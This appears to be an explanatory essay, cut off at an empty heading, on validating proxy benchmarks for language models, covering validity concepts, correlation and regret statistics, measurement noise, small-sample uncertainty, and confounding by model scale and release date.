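# Validating Proxy Benchmarks: Correlation with Downstream Performance Across Model Scales

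## What a proxy benchmark is and what would make it valid

A proxy benchmark is a cheap test whose score stands in for an outcome that is expensive, slow or dangerous to observe. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, routinely use such tests because most of the outcomes they care about can be observed only after months of training or after release. Validation means checking empirically whether a given test's score is a good substitute for the outcome.

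Suppose a developer has two large collections of text and can train the next big model on only one of them. Training a big model on each would show which collection is better, but it would double the cost. So the developer trains two small models, one on each collection, gives both the same exam-style questions, and picks the collection whose small model scores higher. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, describe this as common practice. To find out how often it leads to the right choice, they trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, with three runs of each combination from different random starting points.

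The developer has made two substitutions here. The exam stands in for what the developer actually wants, which is presumably a model that people find useful, and the small model stands in for the big one. The exam is usually called a proxy evaluation, usefulness the target outcome, and the small models proxy models. The small model's exam score relies on both substitutions, but either can fail on its own. That score might perfectly predict the big model's exam score while neither has much to do with usefulness. Or the exam might be an excellent guide to usefulness among big models but so hard for small ones that they are all guessing.

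Magnusson and colleagues found that dataset rankings at 150 million parameters agreed with those at one billion for about 80% of pairs, a share they call decision accuracy. This is evidence only about the second substitution. Their target outcome was itself a set of benchmark scores, so the result doesn't show whether those benchmarks matter to anyone.

### What the developer trains and what the exam scores

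A language model is first pretrained on an enormous quantity of text. At each point in the text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Progress is usually measured by the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 in natural logarithms. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of chosen material, such as requests paired with good answers. The training recipe is the full set of choices that go into training a model, including data, architecture and learning rate.

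Model scale means the size of the model and the amount of training it receives. A standard approximation puts training compute at 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter, so their billion-parameter models processed 100 billion tokens, for roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A model with 150 million parameters and 15 billion tokens needs 1.35 × 10¹⁹, or about 2% as much. Small runs are attractive because, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute falls with the square of model size.

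In the ten multiple-choice benchmarks that Magnusson and colleagues used, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each candidate answer, adjusts it for length, and counts the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. Accuracy is the share of questions counted as correct. With four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, and differences between models scoring near that level are mostly noise. One of the ten benchmarks, a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, gave only trivial scores even at a billion parameters.

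Accuracy also discards information. Suppose further training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.30 while one wrong answer stays at 0.40. The model still gets the question wrong, even though the probability it gives to the right answer has tripled. Evaluators can average this probability, called the answer likelihood, over questions and use it as a separate score, so one exam can supply several proxies.

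### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced much the same problem decades earlier when testing job applicants. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the vocabulary that most later discussions use. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a later outcome. To study it, a tester gives a test, later observes the outcome in the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer with no interest in wooden blocks gives applicants a block test because the score may predict job performance. A small model's exam score is used in the same way to predict the big model's accuracy.

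Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. It becomes important when no observable outcome adequately defines the concept, as with "reasoning". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that its designers offer as a probe of reasoning. Solving these problems also takes reading comprehension and calculation, and a model could fail at either. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning in general.

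*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes two checks that should be used together, and they can test a claim that a benchmark measures reasoning even without a definitive measure of reasoning to compare against. Convergent validity requires that tests of the same concept agree, preferably when they use very different methods. For example, a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark and a free-response one should rank models similarly. Discriminant validity requires that a test agree less with tests of other concepts, so a bias benchmark shouldn't rank models the same way a reasoning benchmark does.

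Some tests fail the second check, even though it seems obvious. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at .23 to .31, but with the parts of an ordinary mental alertness test at .29 to .48, so the test gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as separate from mental alertness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but it ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

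Campbell and Fiske also warned that every score reflects both the concept being tested and the method of testing it, so two tests may agree only because they share a method, such as multiple-choice questions. Desai and colleagues found that some benchmarks with a common format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks with a common concept.

External validity comes instead from the design of experiments. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963), writing about research on teaching, distinguished it from internal validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment, and external validity concerns which other populations, settings and measurements the effect extends to. For a model developer, external validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other models, recipes or settings.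 For example, if dataset A beat dataset B at 150 million parameters, the developer wants to know whether A still wins at a hundred times the size, or with a different learning rate.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) links the two substitutions to different threats to validity. Replacing the big model with a small one chiefly threatens external validity, since the experiment measures the intended outcome but on a different model. Replacing the outcome threatens construct validity, even when the full-sized model is tested. The paper also describes a third substitution, in which the treatment is replaced. To learn how much sensitive text a model would leak if the text appeared once in pretraining, privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that text several times. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so this method tends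 to exaggerate the leak.

König and colleagues argue that small runs alone, however many, cannot establish that small runs predict large ones. Someone has to train some large models and check whether the predictions hold. Validating a proxy therefore requires the large training runs it was meant to avoid. This is worthwhile only if the result carries over to later decisions, which is itself a claim of external validity.

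### What a correlation supports

If the large runs exist and the correlation is high, the result can validate a specific inference from the benchmark's scores, but not the benchmark itself. As Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." They imagine a questionnaire that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. To predict sweating, one needs only that number and a description of the conditions. But if someone claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, the same .50 has rival explanations (perhaps the questionnaire measures academic ambition), and only further evidence of other kinds can decide between them.

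The 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* gives an example of a sound prediction that doesn't justify a decision. A school district tests children before kindergarten and turns away the low scorers. If high scorers do perform better in kindergarten, the score predicts readiness. But that correlation can't support a claim that the screening does the children the most good, because the low scorers may be the ones who would gain most from attending.

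The same goes for benchmarks. Evidence that an exam score ranks datasets correctly supports using it to choose datasets. It doesn't show that the winning model "reasons", and it doesn't justify releasing that model to hospitals.

For a narrow, repeated decision, it seems largely right that a developer, like the employer with the blocks, needn't care what the test measures as long as it predicts. A choice of training data needn't wait until everyone agrees on a definition of reasoning. But Cronbach and Meehl point out that practical users repeatedly have to make predictions in situations where nobody has yet measured the correlation, and must then rely on some idea of what the score reflects. A developer faces this problem with a new model family or a new kind of training data.

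The target outcome needs scrutiny too. Cronbach and Meehl describe checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, which may sample the trait no better than the test does. If a developer validates one exam against another, a high correlation may show only that the two have the same faults.

### How often benchmark designers argue for validity

Researchers don't validate benchmarks very often, and when they do, they usually don't use this kind of evidence. The most systematic count is the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445,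 each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about every article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring, and the article's conclusions.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% define what they measure, though the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles report uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare models, so in most of them a reader can't tell a real difference from luck. And 53.4% offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, though this count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggest that their design captures users' intentions better.

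The review's main text reports that 31.2% of articles compare their results with a more realistic setting. According to its codebook, most of these (119) are cases where the reviewer noted that the benchmark was itself realistic. Only 23 articles, about one in twenty of all those reviewed, compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, as one might compare a model's score on medical exam questions with its value to practising doctors. Such a comparison is not a full predictive study, but it is the closest thing the review counts.

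These figures have some limitations. One primary reviewer coded each article, and where two did so independently (46 articles), their agreement was moderate, at .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential in practice. Most importantly, it counts arguments for validity, and a benchmark can predict well even if its designers never checked. Still, more recent work doesn't suggest that the gap has closed. Desai and colleagues write that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that validation is hard in practice because evaluators usually publish total scores and discard the answers to individual questions. When newer models score higher, readers can't tell from the total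 whether the models are more capable or the test questions leaked.

### What to settle before computing anything

Validating a proxy benchmark has to start with naming a measurable outcome for it to predict, because a score can't be correlated with something as vague as "usefulness". The outcome could be the large model's accuracy on a particular exam, the share of its code that engineers accept, or, for a safety evaluation, its rate of misbehaviour in use. A proxy may predict one of these outcomes but not the others.

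The validation should also use models that differ in the same way as the real candidates will. The openly available models in Desai and colleagues' collection range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. A test could rank models across that range very well and still be useless to the developer in the opening example, whose two candidates are the same size and differ only in their data.

Whether a proxy is valid also depends on the decision it is used for, because that determines which errors matter. Choosing between two datasets only requires ranking them correctly, so a score that is twenty points too low for both does no harm. The same error could be disastrous when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because that decision depends on the score itself.

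Researchers should write all of this down before they see the results. Magnusson and colleagues had roughly ten benchmarks and five ways of scoring each, which makes about fifty candidate proxies. With only a few large models to check against, some of the fifty will match the outcome by luck. Cronbach and Meehl's rule that a tester who rescores a test after a disappointing result must validate the new scoring on fresh data applies here too.

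## Choosing a measure of agreement between proxy and outcome

Each tested model has a proxy score and an outcome, and several statistics can summarize how well the two agree across models. These statistics can lead to different conclusions from the same data because they suit different decisions. The following invented example gives both values for five models, in percentage points.

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
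|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Outcome | 10 | 14 | 12 | 30 | 28 |

The proxy separates the two good models from the three poor ones, but it wrongly puts C above B and E above D.

### Correlations of scores and of ranks

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x* is a model's proxy score and *y* is its outcome. A bar means the average, and Σ means the sum over models. In the example, the numerator is 520 and the two sums under the square root are 1,000 and 356.8, so *r* = 0.87.

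Because *r* depends on distances from the average, one or two extreme models can produce nearly all of it. Machine translation researchers use automatic metrics as a proxy for human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, for example, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) examined a metric that correlated at 0.92 with human ratings of 22 English-to-German systems. When they removed two outliers, including a terrible system that the metric had correctly scored low, the correlation fell to −0.01, or essentially no linear relation.

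Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks instead of scores. When no two models tie, it simplifies to

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four of the five models are one place out, so Σ*d*² = 4 and *ρ* = 0.8. A curved relationship does no harm to *ρ* as long as it always rises. The research organisation Epoch AI prefers it to Pearson's *r* for comparing benchmarks for roughly this reason, since scores flatten out as models approach the maximum. The price is that swapping two neighbours costs the same whether they are almost identical or far apart.

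Kendall's *τ* is also based on order, but it counts pairs of models:

*τ* = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Five models make ten pairs. The proxy gets eight right and two wrong, so *τ* = 0.6.

### Pairs, picks and predictions

Decision accuracy, the share of pairs the proxy puts in the right order, gives the same information as *τ* on a different scale when there are no ties. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) derive the relationship in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*. If a share *a* of the pairs is right, then 1 − *a* is wrong, so *τ* = *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1. Decision accuracy is therefore (*τ* + 1)/2, or 80% in the example. Random guessing would get 50%, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. With ties, the formula no longer holds, and the researcher has to decide how to count them. *Ties Matter*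 (2023) proposes counting a pair as correct if the proxy orders it correctly or correctly predicts a tie.

Counting pairs is a coarse measure when there are few models. Ten pairs allow only eleven possible values, and Thompson and colleagues found that 21 translation metrics, tested on 14 systems, shared just eleven distinct scores. Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, replaces the right-or-wrong score for each pair with 1 − |*p* − *q*|, where *p* is the p-value from a test of whether the first system has the better outcome and *q* is the p-value from the same test on the proxy scores. If the outcomes don't show which system is better (*p* = 0.5) and the proxy strongly favours one, the pair scores about 0.5 whichever system the proxy favours. This seems right for D and E, which are only two points apart.

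A developer who will train one model and discard the rest cares mainly about regret, the loss from picking the proxy's favourite:

regret = best available outcome − outcome of the proxy's favourite

E ranks first on the proxy and scores 28, while D would have scored 30, so the regret is 2 points. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, use a shortlist version of regret, which compares the best option overall with the best among the proxy's top *k*. For *k* = 2 the regret here is zero, because D is on the shortlist. The *k* = 2 regret is the relevant measure for a developer with the budget for two large runs.

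Calculating prediction error usually requires converting the proxy score into a predicted outcome. In the example, the best-fitting line gives a predicted outcome of 0.52 × proxy score − 12.4. The absolute error for each model is |predicted − actual|, and it averages 3.2 points. (Dividing by the actual value gives the relative error.) This average is optimistic because the line was fitted to the same five models. For model C, the line predicts 18.8 and the actual outcome is 12, an error of 6.8. A line fitted to the other four models predicts 20.5 for C, and the resulting error of 8.5 is closer to what a developer would face with a new model.

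The table shows the effect on each statistic of lowering E's outcome from 28 to 18. E is still second best, so the rank-based statistics don't change, even though picking E would now be a serious mistake.

| Statistic | Decision it suits | Example | With E at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | Converting scores to outcomes along a straight line | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Spearman's *ρ* | Ordering a whole field of options | 0.8 | 0.8 |
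| Kendall's *τ* | Ordering a field, judged pair by pair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Decision accuracy | Choosing between two options | 80% | 80% |
| Regret | Picking one winner from the field | 2 points | 12 points |
| Mean absolute prediction error | Comparing an outcome with a fixed limit | 3.2 points | 4.2 points |

### Ranking against level

None of the first five statistics depends on whether the proxy predicts the level of the outcome correctly. Suppose conditions change after the validation and every outcome falls by 8 points. The correlations, decision accuracy and regret stay the same, but the line fitted before the change still predicts 29.2 for E, which now scores 20. A developer who releases any model with a predicted score above 25 would release E by mistake.

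In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) found an error of this kind when they asked language models to predict how various changes would affect simulated bank call centres. On average, every model they ranked got the direction of each effect right. But the models predicted that an AI voice agent would raise repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, when the simulated rise was 0.10. A manager relying on those forecasts would correctly expect more repeat calls but badly overestimate the extra work.

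Forecasts can also have small errors and still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models will score 30 and 28, and the forecasts are 28.5 and 29.5. Each forecast is off by only 1.5 points, but the order is wrong. The right order is guaranteed only when each error is less than half the gap between the scores, which here means less than one point. So a developer choosing between close candidates can't rely on a low average error to identify the better one.

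*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) tested, on the same benchmarks, how well small models predict the ranking of datasets and the score of a larger model. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, models with 60 million parameters ordered 94.5% of pairs of datasets the same way as billion-parameter models did, but a curve fitted to smaller models missed the score of a 13-billion-parameter model by 8.44%. On CommonsenseQA, the small models ordered only 65.8% of pairs correctly, while the curve missed by 0.59%. The two experiments used different models, so they don't show a single proxy succeeding at ranking and failing at predicting scores. They do suggest that how well a benchmark predicts rankings is a poor guide to how well it predicts scores.

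### How noise lowers a correlation

All of this treats the numbers as exact, which they never are. Heineman and colleagues looked at the last 30 saved versions of a billion-parameter model from one training run, and its accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Random error of this sort pulls a correlation towards zero. The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the differences between models that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement:

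reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of outcome)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.4, or about 0.57. A researcher could easily reject an excellent proxy because of that number.

A benchmark's reliability depends on how much the models being compared differ. If the noise variance is 4, reliability is 0.9 for a varied group of models whose true scores have a variance of 36, but 0.5 for a group of close competitors whose true scores have a variance of 4. This probably helps explain why, in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024), pairs of benchmarks agreed less about models adjacent in rank than about models drawn at random from the whole range.

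Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula is meant to recover the true correlation, but the reliabilities are themselves estimates, and the result is meaningless when the divisor is badly estimated and close to zero. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tried this correction on two measures of how hard training images are, with two training runs per measure. It produced impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, in 70 of 100 image classes, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the correction's mean squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs. Their own procedure applies a correction only if both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then divides by cautious upper estimates.

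Reducing the noise is safer than correcting for it. Averaging *K* independent measurements raises a reliability of *R* to *KR* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*R*], so four runs raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. In the example above, that would increase the observed correlation from 0.57 to 0.72.

The formula also assumes that the errors in proxy and outcome are independent. If both scores come from the same training run, a lucky run raises both, and the observed correlation can be too high. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of their two measures when both came from the same run.

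### How little a few models prove

Even with perfect measurement, a correlation from a handful of models is a rough estimate. The usual confidence interval for Pearson's *r* uses Fisher's transformation:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with standard error 1/√(*n* − 3)

The researcher takes the values 1.96 standard errors above and below *z* and converts them back to correlations. For *r* = 0.7 from ten models, *z* is 0.867 and the standard error is 0.378, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.92. The proxy could be nearly useless or excellent. With fifty models and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.52 to 0.82. Even the correlation of 0.87 in the five-model example has an interval from −0.05 to 0.99.

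For Spearman's *ρ* the same method works with a somewhat larger standard error, √[(1 + *ρ*²/2)/(*n* − 3)]. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses it to compare rankings of ten models. With fewer than ten models, an exact permutation test is more trustworthy, and *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses one. Five models have 120 possible orderings, and 14 put at most two pairs in the wrong order. A proxy that ordered the models at random would therefore do at least as well as the one in the example about 12% of the time.

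Adding test questions doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few models. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.94 between its multiple-choice and open-ended parts across eleven models. It has 6,077 questions, but resampling them still leaves only eleven models. The correlation was 0.955 among the seven open-weight models and 0.208 among the four proprietary ones. With only four models, the interval for the proprietary correlation runs from −0.94 to 0.97, so we can't tell from these data whether the relationship fails for proprietary models.

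The models usually aren't independent either. A set of ten may include three versions of one model and four fine-tuned copies of another, with shared data and quirks. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and about 0.90 within series of checkpoints from controlled training runs. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models' verdicts on software packages overlapped so much that they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. That figure is for votes and doesn't carry over directly to a correlation between benchmarks. But if the ten models behind *r* = 0.7 came from four families, and each family behaved like a single model, the confidence interval would stretch from −0.80 to 0.99. A sensible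 minimum is to report the number of families beside the number of models, and to recompute the result with each family left out in turn.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, because they found that the standard deviation of *τ* approached 0.25 with small random subsets of models. They also recommend that the models span the whole available range. This suits general comparisons of benchmarks, but not a developer whose candidate models all perform similarly.

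### Fixing the threshold in advance

In the five-model example, the proxy meets a threshold of 0.8 on Pearson's *r*, Spearman's *ρ* and decision accuracy, but not on Kendall's *τ*. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's *r* between benchmarks is typically about 0.2 higher than *τ*, yet some researchers apply the same cutoff to both score and rank correlations. A plan written before the results are known therefore has to specify the statistic, the threshold and the rule for outliers.

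Siddiqui and Perera tested whether their simulated call centres ranked models in the same order as 33 real organisational changes did. Before running the benchmark, they set five criteria, including a *ρ* of at least 0.6, a 95% interval entirely above zero, and a *ρ* of at least 0.4 after dropping any one model or any one source of real changes. Across twelve models, *ρ* was 0.92, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.92, and the benchmark ordered 89% of pairs correctly. They also identified the choices they made later, including the final set of real changes. The interval comes from resampling the real changes, so it doesn't reflect the small number of models. Ten of the twelve models came from four developers, so dropping one model at a time doesn't show whether the result depends on one developer's models.

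Perlitz and colleagues object to predetermined cutoffs because the threshold for high agreement depends on the models and the reference benchmark. They would collect the agreement scores of many existing benchmarks with the same reference, and accept a new benchmark if its score is no more than one standard deviation below the average of those scores. A researcher can still commit to this rule in advance. Its weakness is that a new benchmark can pass while predicting the outcome poorly, if the existing benchmarks all predict it poorly too.

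When a proxy will be used to make a decision, the threshold should depend on how much a wrong choice would cost. A developer might accept a regret of up to one point because a larger loss would cost more than a second big training run. The proxy should also outperform any predictor that is already available for free. In Siddiqui and Perera's data, ranking the models by price alone ordered 67% of pairs correctly, so a new benchmark that reached 70% would have added very little.

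## Separating the proxy's information from model size and release date

Ranking models by price worked fairly well in the call-centre study, presumably because expensive models tend to be larger and newer, and such models tend to be better at almost everything. The same tendency makes almost any two benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A developer should therefore expect a benchmark chosen at random to have a correlation of roughly 0.7 with the target outcome.

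*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, uses a capability measure that has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's capability index across 504 models. The measure also has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models, so its agreement with Epoch's index is weaker validation than it appears. The paper acknowledges that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks."

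### How the range of models sets the correlation

Suppose that a proxy score and an outcome each equal a model's scale plus independent noise:

proxy = *S* + *e*₁

outcome = *S* + *e*₂

Here *S* is scale, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The noise covers measurement error and anything else about the model that affects one score but not the other. Since the two scores have only *S* in common, their covariance is the variance of *S*, and

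*r* = Var(*S*) / [Var(*S*) + 1]

The correlation therefore depends on which models the researcher includes. The last column of the table gives the decision accuracy, assuming scale and noise are normally distributed.

| Variance of scale | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 0 (all models the same size) | 0 | 50% |

If scale is measured in doublings of the parameter count, models spread evenly on that scale from 0.5 billion to about 61 billion parameters have a variance of 4. Models spread evenly from 7 billion to about 23 billion have a variance of 0.25.

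Scale is a confounder in this example. It raises both scores and so makes them correlate, even though neither score provides any information about the other beyond what scale does. The correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because of range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when the group under study varies less. The developer in the opening example has two candidates of the same size, so choosing between them by this proxy would be no better than choosing at random.

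A wide range of release dates, like a wide range of model sizes, can raise the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts two benchmarks in its collection. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete, has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart rank in a similar order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other benchmarks can be lower even if it is just as good a test.

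### Partial correlation

The partial correlation estimates how strongly the proxy and the outcome would correlate among models of the same scale:

*r*(PO·S) = (*r*(PO) − *r*(PS) × *r*(OS)) / √[(1 − *r*(PS)²) × (1 − *r*(OS)²)]

P is the proxy, O is the outcome and S is scale. The partial correlation is the correlation between what remains of the proxy and outcome scores after subtracting a straight-line fit of each on scale. In the wide group, the proxy and the outcome each correlate with scale at 0.894. The product of those correlations is 0.8, the same as the correlation between proxy and outcome, so the numerator and the partial correlation are both zero.

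Now suppose the proxy does carry some information of its own, because half of each noise term's variance comes from a skill that affects both scores. The other half is still independent. The correlation in the wide group rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, a change that would be hard to detect with ten or twenty models. But the partial correlation is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A proxy that is useless at a fixed size can therefore look almost as good across all sizes as one that is quite informative at a fixed size.

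The adjustment is only as good as the measure of scale. Parameter count, for example, leaves out the number of training tokens and the quality of the data. If the recorded scale equals the true scale plus an error of variance 1, the useless proxy in the original example has a partial correlation of (0.8 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44. So a correlation that remains after adjustment doesn't prove that the proxy measures anything other than scale.

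### The general capability factor

Factor analysis extends this reasoning from two tests to many. It treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved quantities, called factors, plus a part specific to that benchmark. When all the benchmarks correlate positively, one factor usually accounts for most of the differences between models. For language models, this is the general capability factor.

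*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.50 for cognitive tests in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Scores on this factor had a rank correlation of 0.62 with parameter count, and they rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that.

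Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size. He took the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped scaling law that predicts the score from the logarithm of the parameter count. Subtracting these predictions from the actual scores lowered the mean rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

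That drop shows that size accounts for some of the average correlation, but three quarters of it remains. Some of what remains may come from aspects of scale that parameter count doesn't capture, since the curves explained only 12% to 52% of the variance in each task.

Kearns also makes the stronger claim that the general factor is illusory. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share, whereas the two largest factors in his own model explained 41% and 36%. But his model adds both parameter count and a transformation of the scores that allows for S-shaped curves. A version with the transformation but without parameter count gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have broken up because of the transformation, not the adjustment for size.

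Developers mostly don't publish parameter counts for the most capable models, so researchers have to adjust for something else. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for release date. It uses data from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

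The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu subtracted a linear date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. On the 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for compute as well as date didn't increase the drop.

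Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar pattern in 19 models and five benchmarks. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, explained 90% of the variance before he removed the date trend and 77% afterwards.

In all three datasets, much of the shared variation in benchmark scores remains after adjusting for model size or release date. Researchers disagree about what explains it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. Models may have one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities, which developers improve together because customers want all of them.

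The essay finds a little evidence for the second possibility. After general capability, the second component of its data is only borderline significant, but models score high on it if they are good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, has concentrated on agentic coding. This possibility matters for validation because a proxy that works only while developers improve everything at once could stop predicting as soon as one developer changes its priorities.

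### Why two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

When benchmark scores share a strong general factor, a new benchmark may add little information. Zhu examined this for four economic benchmarks, which are meant to stand in for paid professional work or for multi-step tasks that use tools. He applied two tests and got opposite results.

The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form their own factor once the date trend is removed. Zhu chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which retains a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same dimensions. Only one factor was retained, so the economic benchmarks failed the test. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but a test of general knowledge also loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks.

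In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. He summarised the eleven either as a plain average or as three factor scores, estimating the factors without the models whose scores he was predicting. By this test, a single index of capability misses some predictive information. With ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with the three factors (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1.

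The results are compatible because the tests have very different thresholds. With only 96 configurations, random data can produce a second factor that explains as much variance as one and a half benchmarks. The second factor in the real data explained less than one benchmark's worth before the date adjustment. A factor that weak can't pass parallel analysis, but it can still improve predictions slightly and consistently, which is enough to pass the predictive test.

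The predictive result also depends on the learner, the method that turns the summaries into predictions. With two linear learners, the three factors predicted all four economic benchmarks better than the average did. With two learners built from decision trees, the average predicted better, and the errors for the three factors were 0.23 and 0.18 higher. Zhu gives the linear learners more weight because they predicted more accurately, which is reasonable, but his advance plan hadn't specified a learner.

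Even if we accept the linear result, we can conclude little from it about economic work in particular. The three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks slightly more on average (0.048), and the predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three economic benchmarks. The result suggests that the leaderboard as a whole measures more than one thing. Neither test compares the benchmarks with anything outside the leaderboard, so neither can show that the benchmarks predict performance in paid work.

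### Using the shared factor to predict

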